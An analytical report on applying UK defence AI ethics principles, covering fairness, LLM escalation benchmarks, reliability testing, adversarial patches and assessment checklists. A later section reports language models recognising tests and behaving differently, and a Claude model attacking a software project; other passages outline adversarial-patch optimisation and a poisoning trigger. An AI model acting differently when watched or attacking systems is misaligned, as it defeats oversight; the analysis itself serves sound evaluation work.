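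To prove this, call those two averages *x* and *y*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so *b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*. Rearranging gives *b*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *b*)*y*. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means that prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold together only in that case or when the base rates are equal. The result also applies to human judges, so handing the decision back to an intelligence officer would not avoid it.

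The theorem does not make any particular number of wrongful flags inevitable. Suppose analysts check every flag in the first district against an independent source. The check clears four-fifths of the wrongly flagged civilians and mistakenly clears 5% of the flagged fighters. The number of wrongly flagged civilians falls from 225 to 45, or 0.5% of the district's civilians, close to the rate in the second district. Precision rises to 95% and is no longer equal across the two districts, but the check protects the civilians who were at greater risk.

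Setting separate thresholds would take less work. The army could require a higher score before it flags anyone in the first district, and accept that it would miss more fighters there. Separate thresholds are easier to defend for districts than for ethnic or religious groups, because with groups the army would have to record who belonged to each and treat two people differently on the same evidence.

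My example gave the base rates, but a real army would have to estimate them. If it believes that 10% of a district's residents are fighters because it has searched there most often, the feedback described earlier has already biased the calculation. Chouldechova observes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. For flags that can lead to detention or death, the ministry should give most weight to how many innocent people in each community are wrongly flagged, because they are the people the mistake harms.

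### Bias in advice from language models

Language models that suggest courses of action can favour force or treat countries differently. These biases are harder to assess than errors in identifying vehicles because a crisis seldom has one correct answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues had five models act as decision-makers for rival nations. All five showed some initial escalation, and a few runs ended in sudden violence.

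*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger test by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. They wrote 400 scenarios and inserted different countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1) recommended force for the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when the researchers used only scenarios common to all five countries. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports the same tendency in all eight models of an expanded test, and also reports more escalatory advice for France.

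Later results are less clear about whether such models would push the UK towards war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios, asking each version of a question five times and shuffling the answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. The average share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states.

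The United States was among the countries that received the most forceful advice in one test, but it received the least forceful advice in the other. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests covered different kinds of force and used different models. Still, a simple bias for or against a country does not explain both results.

The differences between countries may reflect their stated nuclear policies rather than bias. Some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and in a smaller check, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that calling such a difference a bias requires a neutral reference point, which their test does not have.

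Inconsistency is easier to establish. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know whether another run would give a different answer.

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In the version where the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53% to 13%. Translation errors cannot explain the whole effect, because when given the English prompt, Claude launched in 37% of runs if told to reason in Japanese and 93% if told to reason in English. Five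 other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

One of those five, GPT-5.2, launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition. In the nuclear benchmark, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis responses, like all the other models. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win and made a launch the surest way to win. An "escalation rate" therefore means little without a description of the test, and neither figure predicts what the model would advise in a British headquarters.

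The ministry would need to test the whole system it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents. Testers could repeat each question, vary the country and language, and compare the answers with those of experienced officers, a reference point the published tests lack. If the model recommended force too readily, the ministry could train it to favour restraint. That would be deliberate weighting, and under JSP 936 the team would also have to consider its harms, such as the model failing to recommend a show of force that might have deterred an attack.

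## Reliability, robustness and security

Repeated testing is also the main evidence that a system meets the fifth principle, which requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A drone's vehicle-recognition software is reliable if it identifies vehicles correctly as often as it needs to in the conditions its designers planned for. It is robust if it responds sensibly to things they did not plan for, perhaps by reporting a carnival float as "unknown". It is secure if an enemy cannot easily deceive it, steal its data or shut it down.

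In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a reliable system's outputs may not be fully predictable, as long as its behaviour stays within acceptable limits. The training card *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* quotes the official requirement that systems be "suitably reliable" and that the ministry keep reviewing and testing the limits. The word "suitably" leaves each project to decide how reliable its system must be. Security also covers accidental data loss and the way AI interacts with the systems around it. For example, a recogniser that works perfectly could still cause a wrongful strike if a hacked navigation system gave it the wrong position.

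The directive adds resilience and maintainability, which the 2022 policy does not mention. Resilience is the ability to manage a failure and recover from it, and maintainability is how easily engineers can correct errors and update the software. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* defines maintainability to cover changes by new team members as well as by the original developers. This matters because defence equipment may outlast the company that wrote its software.

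### From requirement to code

Engineers can prove a lot about ordinary software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a drone must turn back when its battery falls to 30%, for example, a programmer writes code for that rule and a tester tries the drone at 31%, 30% and 29%. An inspector can also trace the code back to the requirement that explains it.

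A learned requirement such as "recognise army fuel trucks" cannot be traced to specific code, because no line contains the rule. The requirement itself may also be vague. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* calls this "under-specificity", a gap between what people want from AI and the specifications that developers work from.

According to *Artificial intelligence* (2023) by EPSF, the French rail safety authority, a conventional program gives the expected result if its rules are complete and the computer carries them out correctly. A learned program can carry out every calculation correctly and still give the wrong answer, because some of the learned numbers are wrong. EPSF traces such errors to three causes: a type of model that cannot fully separate the categories, training data that leave out real situations, and training that settles on numbers that are not the best available.

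Because a requirement cannot be traced to a line of code in a trained model, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to show that the training method and data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. If an image recogniser must work at dusk, for example, its data must include images taken at dusk. This is weaker evidence than a traced line of code, because a model can learn the wrong pattern from suitable images. The ministry therefore wants a recorded argument for choosing AI over other technology in systems with major or higher risk. It also accepts that the weaknesses in assurance will be too great in some applications, and forbids the use of AI in them.

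### Building the evidence

The evidence starts with the operational design domain, which for the recogniser might be farmland in daylight, seen by one type of camera from 200 to 600 metres. The team must also restrict the system's behaviour to make its risks easier to measure. It could confine the drone to a mapped area, limit the length of each mission, or let the software flag vehicles but not guide weapons.

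Ordinary software, which engineers can trace and test, can often enforce a restriction of this kind. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the ministry's science laboratory, provide templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components, including designs that use a safety monitor. A monitor that turns the drone back at the edge of its area does not need to recognise vehicles.

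The team must then set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. A single accuracy figure is rarely a good target. EPSF gives the example of software that identifies what is on the track ahead of a driverless train. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up past smoke, because stopping beside a fire would be dangerous. Mistaking a rock for a tree makes no difference, because the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The targets should therefore focus on the mistakes that lead to the wrong action.

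Using separate data for training, testing and verification prevents developers from judging a system on data they used to build or select it. If developers build 20 versions of a recogniser and keep the one that scores best on 500 test images, part of its score is luck. If every version had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were unrelated, the best would typically score about 92%. A verification team would remove this inflation by testing the chosen version on new images.

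Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. A recogniser that labels vehicles within ten seconds could pass verification but fail validation if operators have only five seconds to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence requires both to cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. For the recogniser, that would include flights at 200 and 600 metres and vehicles half hidden by trees.

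Teams must also demonstrate that a system behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for. A targeting aid can fail safe by stopping its recommendations in thick fog. A ship's missile defence cannot simply switch off during an attack, so its designers may want it to fail operational, meaning that it keeps working in a reduced form.

Monitoring has to continue once a system is in use, because accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the software. EPSF gives the examples of ageing sensors, a differently coloured windscreen in front of the camera and new types of railway signal. It also wants operators to record the system's inputs, so that investigators can replay an accident.

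The correct answers may not be known in the field, but a system's accuracy can still be estimated from its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one common family of such methods tends to overestimate accuracy when conditions change. These estimates are therefore least reliable under changing conditions, which is when the army most needs them, so people still have to check a sample of outputs against other evidence.

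Every update requires more testing, because a model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones. A recogniser retrained on desert images may get worse at finding vehicles in woodland, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Earlier test results can still serve as evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a method for self-driving cars that uses partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. But a team has to justify that knowledge, which takes time. If it updates its model every month and needs six weeks to verify each version, the troops will always have either an old model or an unverified one.

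### How many trials are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *N* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need enough trials that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the general formula for a confidence level *c*:

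*N* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the system fails once, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. A team whose system fails on trial 250 must therefore either continue to 473 with no further failures or correct the fault and test the new version.

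The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. To make the same claim separately for day and night in each of four kinds of terrain, testers would need 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials.

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. European rail rules, as EPSF describes them, set a target of one failure in a billion hours for technical functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers meet such targets by adding evidence about the design, much of which depends on traceability that learned software lacks.

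The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the formula as a rule of thumb for software that estimates the ages of shoppers who buy restricted goods. They also warn that setting the threshold after seeing the test results can make the software look more reliable than it is.

Independence often fails because similar inputs cause similar mistakes. A drone that mistakes one water tanker for a fuel truck will probably do the same to the next tanker in the convoy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which *x* is the overall failure rate and *λ* is the chance that one failure follows another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

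(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another (*λ* = 90%), failures come in long runs and the chance of passing rises to about 73%. Testers would then need nearly 3,000 trials without a failure to be as confident as they would be after 299 independent ones. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". Their example is a safety system for a nuclear power station.

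More testing may not solve the problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes may only mean that the inputs happened to be easy. Assessors need other evidence to rule this out, such as a record of how varied and difficult the trials were.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

An army can photograph thousands of vehicles on a training ground, but it cannot stage 299 battles. Three hundred images from one afternoon's flight share the same light, camera and terrain, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. The training card on reliability refers to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", the build-up of small difficulties such as bad weather, misunderstandings and broken equipment. A trial with a clean lens and a rested crew leaves out most of this friction.

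Conditions also change between the trial and the war. Engineers call a difference between the data behind a system and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several kinds, and three of them matter for the recogniser:

- Covariate shift: the inputs look different, as when snow covers the vehicles.
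- Label shift: the mix of categories changes, as when the software moves from the front to a road where few vehicles are military.
- Concept shift: the same input now has a different correct label, as when an army starts to carry troops in civilian pick-up trucks.

Pictures of snowy vehicles would help with the first but not the other two. Concept shift is especially dangerous because the images look familiar, so a program that checks for unusual inputs won't detect it.

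Radar images provide recent evidence of how much a change of scene can matter. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99% of them correctly. When Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network, it still scored 73%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could use the ground around the vehicles to identify most of them.

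Shaya trained the network on images of 40 civilian vehicle models from a newer dataset. The training images came from two simple scenes, and the test images came from cities, factories and woodland. Accuracy fell from 97% in the familiar scenes to 23% in the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 31%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. An AI model that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, with 17% accuracy in the new scenes.

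The angle of view had a large effect too. Accuracy was 83–89% at the angle used for training, but it averaged 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from any in the training data, and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training images from the missing angle for most vehicle types reduced accuracy on the remaining few from 22% to 9%, because the network mostly misclassified them as types it had been trained on from that angle. An army that updates its image library for common vehicles could therefore become worse at recognising rare ones.

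These results come from public data, and the newer set contains no military vehicles, so they do not measure the accuracy of any system in service. They show that a score of 99% can be almost useless for predicting performance in a new place. *SULAND v2* (2026) tests software that finds landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The detectors ranked differently on familiar and unfamiliar terrain, and larger models were not consistently more robust. A ministry that buys the winner of a trial at one site could therefore get the wrong product for another.

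### Deception and poisoned data

An enemy raises an AI system's failure rate by deliberately finding and exploiting inputs that make it fail. Even if the system normally fails only once in 1,000 cases, an enemy who finds the pattern that causes the failure can paint it on every vehicle.

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. To make a patch that hides a car from a drone's object detector, an attacker can start with a random pattern and add it to pictures of cars. A program measures the detector's confidence that an object is present, calculates which small changes to the pattern would lower that confidence, makes them and repeats the process thousands of times. Extra rules keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth enough to survive a camera's blur.

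Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed adversarial patches and photographed them from above on and around real vehicles. A patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid on the ground around the vehicle worked best in computer simulations, but the roof patch was more effective outdoors. A test that used only simulated attacks would therefore have misidentified the most effective placement.

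Camouflage can also make detectors less reliable. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflaging the vehicles cut a detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms, from 99.5% to 38.2%. The researchers used photo-editing software to place the vehicles in new backgrounds, so this figure does not come from painted vehicles in a field.

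Both studies tested attacks on detectors that are several years old, and Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. Newer or secret software may be harder to fool. But an enemy may capture a drone and copy its software, and many defence products are built on models that anyone can download. Adding a second type of sensor is a sensible protection, because a printed pattern that fools a camera may not affect a heat sensor.

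Data poisoning happens before a system is built. An attacker who knows that a supplier collects training pictures from the internet could post hundreds of photographs of missile launchers with a small yellow triangle on the side, all labelled as farm machinery. The finished model might recognise ordinary launchers correctly but fail to recognise any launcher with a triangle. Normal tests would not reveal this, because the test images would either contain no triangles or have the same false labels.

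The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to analyse the risk of poisoning, and its rules on recording where data came from also cover third-party data. Suppliers who build on other companies' software must explain why this does not undermine confidence in the result. The data records help establish who took a photograph and when, but they do not establish whether an enemy staged the scene. Teams must also report any known remaining weakness to the risk owner, who must then decide whether to accept a system that an enemy might learn to fool.

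### Consistency and test recognition in language models

General-purpose models are harder to test because they have no narrow domain. A staff officer may ask the same model to summarise a report, count the boats in a photograph and check a fuel calculation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% on consistency, which required a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29 points behind on consistency.

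If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster. Across all the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Repeating a question would expose the other half, where the answers varied, but would only produce another wrong answer to the questions a model always got wrong.

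In tests by Kelly and colleagues, visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, which both matter to anyone who uses a model to read drone images. More reasoning time did little to reduce visual mistakes. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. These scores do not predict how often a model would fail in an office, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

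Unlike a vehicle recogniser, a language model may detect clues that a scenario is a test, such as an invented country or an unusually tidy set of documents, and behave differently as a result. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that the scenario was a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

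The newer Claude models may really be safer. But if a model is careful only when it recognises an exercise, even 2,995 faultless exercises would not show how it behaves in real use. Testers can make exercises harder to recognise by replaying real messages and documents from past operations. The ministry should also start by using the model for low-risk work and check a random sample of what it does, to see how it behaves outside exercises.

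### "Globally at least equivalent"

Testers also need to know what failure rate to aim for. Where AI replaces an existing system or a human decision, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests it may be appropriate to show performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For instance, if software takes over route planning from people, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. Teams must first consider whether the old performance is still acceptable. Another training card, *Measuring Reliability*, treats equivalence as a minimum. So does EPSF, which applies a rule of almost the same name to French railways.

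The standard is attractive because rejecting imperfect software would mean more mistakes if it mislabels 3% of vehicles and analysts mislabel 5%. However, the word "globally" is a problem, because the same number of mistakes can reflect very different failures. Twenty analysts who each make one mistake will probably make 20 different ones, whereas 20 mistakes by software may all involve water tankers in the same district, and every drone with that software will repeat them.

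In the wider set of questions that Kelly and colleagues gave to people, participants did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%), while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. A model could therefore equal an analyst's overall score and still be worse at reading photographs. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, notes that engineers generally understand how traditional military systems fail, but that AI adds failures arising from its data, from attacks and from its work with people. The consultancy NCC Group argues that a claim such as "safer than a human driver" needs separate evidence about types of accident, vulnerable groups and rare catastrophes. Otherwise, companies can select the figures that suit them.

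One remedy comes from French rail practice, where engineers making an explicit safety case assess each hazard separately and set its limit according to how severe the accident could be. Under such a rule, a target-recognition system that made fewer mistakes overall but led to more strikes on ambulances would fail the assessment.

The human baseline may also be imprecise if it rests on few cases. If a review of 60 past decisions finds three mistakes, the measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Software with a 4% error rate might then be much better or much worse than the analysts. The comparison is also unfair if the analysts' figure comes from real operations and the software's from a trial in good weather. Analysts and software should judge the same cases under the same conditions.

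A fair comparison is between the whole team with the software and the whole team without it. Nathan Wood, in an article for *Ethik und Militär*, objects that critics of autonomous weapons judge the reliability of the weapon alone, when they should judge it within the organisation that uses it. He is right, and the objection applies equally to the weapons' supporters. Accurate recognition software could make a team less accurate if the operators stopped looking for themselves.

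That comparison must also account for the amount of work. If analysts examine 1,000 vehicles a day and mislabel 2%, they make 20 mistakes. Software with the same error rate that examines 50,000 vehicles a day makes 1,000. Where the AI does something that nobody did before, such as tracking every vehicle in a city at once, there is no earlier performance to match, so the ministry has to decide how many mistakes to accept.

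## Turning the principles into assessment questions

A team takes five steps to get from a principle to a decision about a real system. It specifies what the principle means for the intended use, writes a question, names the evidence that would answer it, sets a threshold for an acceptable answer (such as how many mistakes to accept), and assigns an owner who must obtain the answer and act on it.

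Suppose a brigade wants software that flags military vehicles in drone video for an analyst, who decides whether to report them. "Is the system reliable?" would be a weak question to ask the supplier, because the supplier could honestly answer "yes" after any successful trial and nobody could show the answer was wrong.

To write a stronger question, the team has to decide which failures matter most. An analyst can dismiss a wrong flag but may never notice a vehicle that the software missed. If about 20 military vehicles cross the area each day and the commander can tolerate two going unflagged, the limit is 10%. The team should set this limit before anyone sees the test results. The question becomes: "On farmland in daylight, from 200 to 600 metres, does the software miss fewer than 10% of military vehicles?" To test this, a team that did not build the software could film 300 vehicles on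 different days and at different sites. Twenty misses or fewer would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the software misses fewer than 10%. The head of testing would be responsible for the question and report the result to the commander, who could refuse software that missed 35 of the 300.

Guidance from the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) includes a check for such gaps. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* requires teams to consider whether every requirement and concern has a suitable method of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". Other American guidance is looser. Blanchard and colleagues criticise the Defense Innovation Unit, another part of the department, for asking teams questions such as "have you clearly defined tasks?" and whether they have identified their stakeholders. These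 questions are hard to answer well without criteria for what counts as a clear task or a stakeholder. A team could answer "yes" to the second after listing the analyst and the drone's pilot but not the farmers below.

### The British toolkit and cards

The UK Ministry of Defence requires every team that develops or uses AI to assess the AI's ethical risks. To help these teams, the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) designed a toolkit that became Part 2 of JSP 936. According to Dstl's *JSP 936* page, the toolkit was not public as of November 2025, but its outline is public because the ministry publishes the minutes of its ethics panel.

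The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minutes of September 2024 describe two stages of assessment. In the first, a triage, the team identifies likely benefits, ethical risks and ways to reduce them. The team can draw on a five-question template, sheets of questions on the principles and a library of earlier projects. If the risk scores medium or higher, the team brings in specialists and the people concerned for the second stage. The result is a log of the risks, the benefits that might justify them and the measures taken in response.

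Dstl's *How can the MOD AI Principles help*, one of the training cards, reproduces the five questions. In shortened form, they are:

- What is the system for, and which human decisions will it replace, support or inform?
- Why use AI, and which alternatives has the team considered?
- Whom might it affect, and how?
- Where will people use it, under what time pressure and alongside which other systems?
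- How might it fail, how might people misuse it, and what might happen if they did not use it?

These open questions help teams discover problems early. The last one might lead the brigade to realise that headquarters could start treating the software's flags as a list of targets. But the questions have no thresholds, so a team can answer all five and still not know whether to proceed. The card presents them as a starting point, with answers recorded in an evidence log that grows with the project.

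Dstl also advises teams to consider the ethical risks of the activity itself before those of the AI. This order helps them separate the intrusion of flying a drone over a village from any harm the software adds. For urgent projects, Dstl recommends looking in the library for similar work, and warns that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage". Teams can sensibly reuse an earlier team's questions, but it is risky to reuse the answers as well, because a miss rate measured in a desert is a poor guide to performance over farmland.

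Teams have to repeat the assessment. Dstl's *How often are ethical risk assessments required?* lists three occasions: the start of a project, any significant change, and regular reviews. A significant change could be an update that lets the system learn in new ways or a move from office use to operations. When Dstl presented the toolkit, panel members discussed how the ministry would find enough experts, and whether the whole team or one person should update the log. Several people can contribute to a log, but one person should be responsible for keeping it current.

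The training cards came from a King's College London team that won a Dstl contract in 2024 and was led by David Whetham, a member of the panel. The team modelled them on an earlier pack of military ethics playing cards, which now exists in 12 languages. Developers discuss the prompts on the AI cards and can follow a link to a longer explanation. Nine cards cover the British principles and how to apply them. The cards lead to a discussion, not a decision, and Dstl states on each that using it does not remove the need for a risk assessment.

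### American and Australian tools

CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) describes the toolkit's core as a six-step assessment called SHIELD. One of the assessment's main products is a list of "Statements of Concern", each describing a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two. For the brigade's software, one might read, "The software may flag water tankers as army fuel trucks." CDAO explains that the team estimates how likely and serious the problem is, prioritises it, proposes a remedy and plans how to monitor whether the remedy works. This format covers most of the steps from principle to decision.

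The toolkit is also designed to limit the work of assessment. Johnson (2025), who led the department's responsible AI team, describes a filter that selects questions by the user's role and a short version for rapid deployment that contains only the most essential questions. A separate risk guide is voluntary. In December 2024, CDAO added a version of the toolkit for generative AI.

In February 2026, CDAO's web page described the toolkit as offering help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August, CDAO had removed the words "and ethical considerations", although it still described the toolkit as a way to apply the department's ethical principles. The edit does not show that the questions changed.

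Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) sorts its questions into five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Its method has three tools. The team uses a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions that the AI supports and how the AI will work with people. The team uses a risk matrix to list each ethical issue with the planned actions, a timetable and the person responsible. For projects above a certain level of risk, the contractor must also write a legal and ethical assurance plan.

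The matrix handles ownership well but measures risk oddly. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the team estimates how much ignoring an issue would threaten the *project's objectives*. A flaw that endangered villagers without delaying the project could therefore score low. Blanchard and colleagues also object that the method does not explain how to derive specific requirements from the five facets.

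The method has still produced useful results. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) applies it to Athena AI, a decision-support system, and reports that people keep legal and ethical responsibility for decisions. Athena AI's developers worked with weapons-law specialists on an assurance framework. DSTG also applied the method to a hypothetical system that would let one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. This exposed gaps in defence policy on training, data and accountability for decisions made with AI. No project team could have closed these gaps alone, so assessment questions can be useful even when they reveal problems that the people answering them cannot solve.

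### ATRACT, a published checklist

ATRACT is the fullest public example of the British principles applied to one project. Four British universities are developing this drone system as a proof of concept to help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. The drone films casualties while sensors on their bodies record heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Software combines the footage and sensor data to estimate how badly each person is hurt, and a medic makes the decision.

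*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, lists requirements under the five British principles and adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (doing no harm) from medical ethics. Most entries are instructions, such as "ensure high-quality data is used". The table turns one entry under each of the five British headings into a question and suggests how to strengthen it.

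| Principle | Question based on the checklist | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Can people challenge a result by having the triage repeated? | A time limit for the repeat |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for errors and for overseeing fixes? | A name and a deadline |
| Understanding | Can the team trace which data and which model led to a recommendation? | An outside auditor's attempt to trace a random sample |
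| Bias and harm mitigation | Does the system treat casualties fairly whatever their race, sex or age? | The largest acceptable difference in missed injuries |
| Reliability | Does the team record false positives and false negatives? | The highest acceptable share of severe injuries missed |

On a short form, the team marks each heading "yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable", then writes out its reasoning. According to *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), this combination is meant to replace box-ticking with informed discussion.

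Ethical limits shaped the data in this project. The researchers could not realistically obtain consent from wounded people on a battlefield, and safeguards in language models stopped them from generating pictures of wounds. So they filmed consenting cadets who acted out injuries, and used a program trained on hospital records to make some of the cadets' vital signs resemble those of patients. This avoided exploiting the wounded but made the data less realistic.

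Lee and colleagues also learned to treat a change of purpose as a design problem. A triage drone could easily become a surveillance drone, and medical equipment used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its legal protection. They recommend "hard stops", fixed limits built into the software, such as a boundary the drone cannot cross. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) singles out these limits as especially relevant to preventing a triage system from becoming a targeting system. One proposed limit is a set of casualty priorities that nobody can override, which is meant to defeat forged orders but is hard to reconcile with the checklist's requirement that medics be able to override the system.

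A threshold such as a survival target means little unless the team also specifies the conditions. A system that saves five of ten casualties in a fairly safe place may have performed badly, but saving one in ten under enemy fire could be a success.

Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) report in *ATRACT* that the software correctly identified 85.7% of the cadets' actions, though it confused some arm and head injuries with other actions. Nearly all the accuracy figures in the paper are multiples of one-seventh, and 85.7% is six out of seven, so the test may have included only seven clips. If it did, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%. They also describe the data set as small and the system as still limited for battlefield use.

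The checklist calls for a data sample "of appropriate quality and size". A team could tick that entry with seven test clips or 7,000. Fairness is similarly hard to assess. Lee and colleagues say they sought images with a wide range of ages and skin tones, while Ahmad and colleagues describe filming young, healthy cadets and thank cadets from one school. The checklist needs numbers before an outsider can judge whether the data met its aims. Lee and colleagues plan to examine how well it worked when they test the prototype.

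### A worked assessment of the vehicle software

The assessment questions for the brigade's vehicle software can include numbers from the start. In this invented case, the software flags vehicles, an analyst checks each flag, and headquarters may use the analyst's report only to order a closer look. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss a similar tool in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, one that would bring weapons or military vehicles in a camera feed to a soldier's attention.

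| Principle | Question | Evidence required | Answer that passes | Answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | What can a wrong flag lead to for a civilian? | A record of how headquarters uses reports in an exercise | All 60 reports led only to a second look | Civilians do not use the system |
| Human-centricity | Does the software help more than a second analyst would? | The same footage given to one analyst, two analysts, and one analyst with the software | They found 78, 85 and 93 of 100 military vehicles, with equally few false reports | The software works faster than a person |
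| Responsibility | Who can switch it off, and does this work? | A named post and records of exercises | The duty officer switched it off within a minute three times, and the analysts carried on | The unit is responsible for safe use |
| Responsibility | Who deals with a repeated error? | The contract and a test with a planted error | The report reached the supplier's named engineer in two hours, and she warned all users that day | The army and the supplier share responsibility |
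| Understanding | Can analysts tell right flags from wrong ones? | A test on 200 flags, 50 of them wrong | They rejected 45 of the 50 wrong flags and accepted 141 of the 150 right ones | Every analyst has completed the course |
| Understanding | Do readers of a report know that software found the vehicle? | A random sample of 50 reports | All 50 mention the software and the analyst's own checks | The manual tells analysts to mention it |
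| Bias and harm mitigation | Which civilian vehicles does it wrongly flag most often? | Error rates for each common type | Tractors, at 4%, below the limit of 5% | The overall rate is only 2% |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Do past flags keep sending drones to the same villages? | Flight plans and logs | One flight in five goes to a random area, and planners compare flags per hour | The software has no data on religion or ethnicity |
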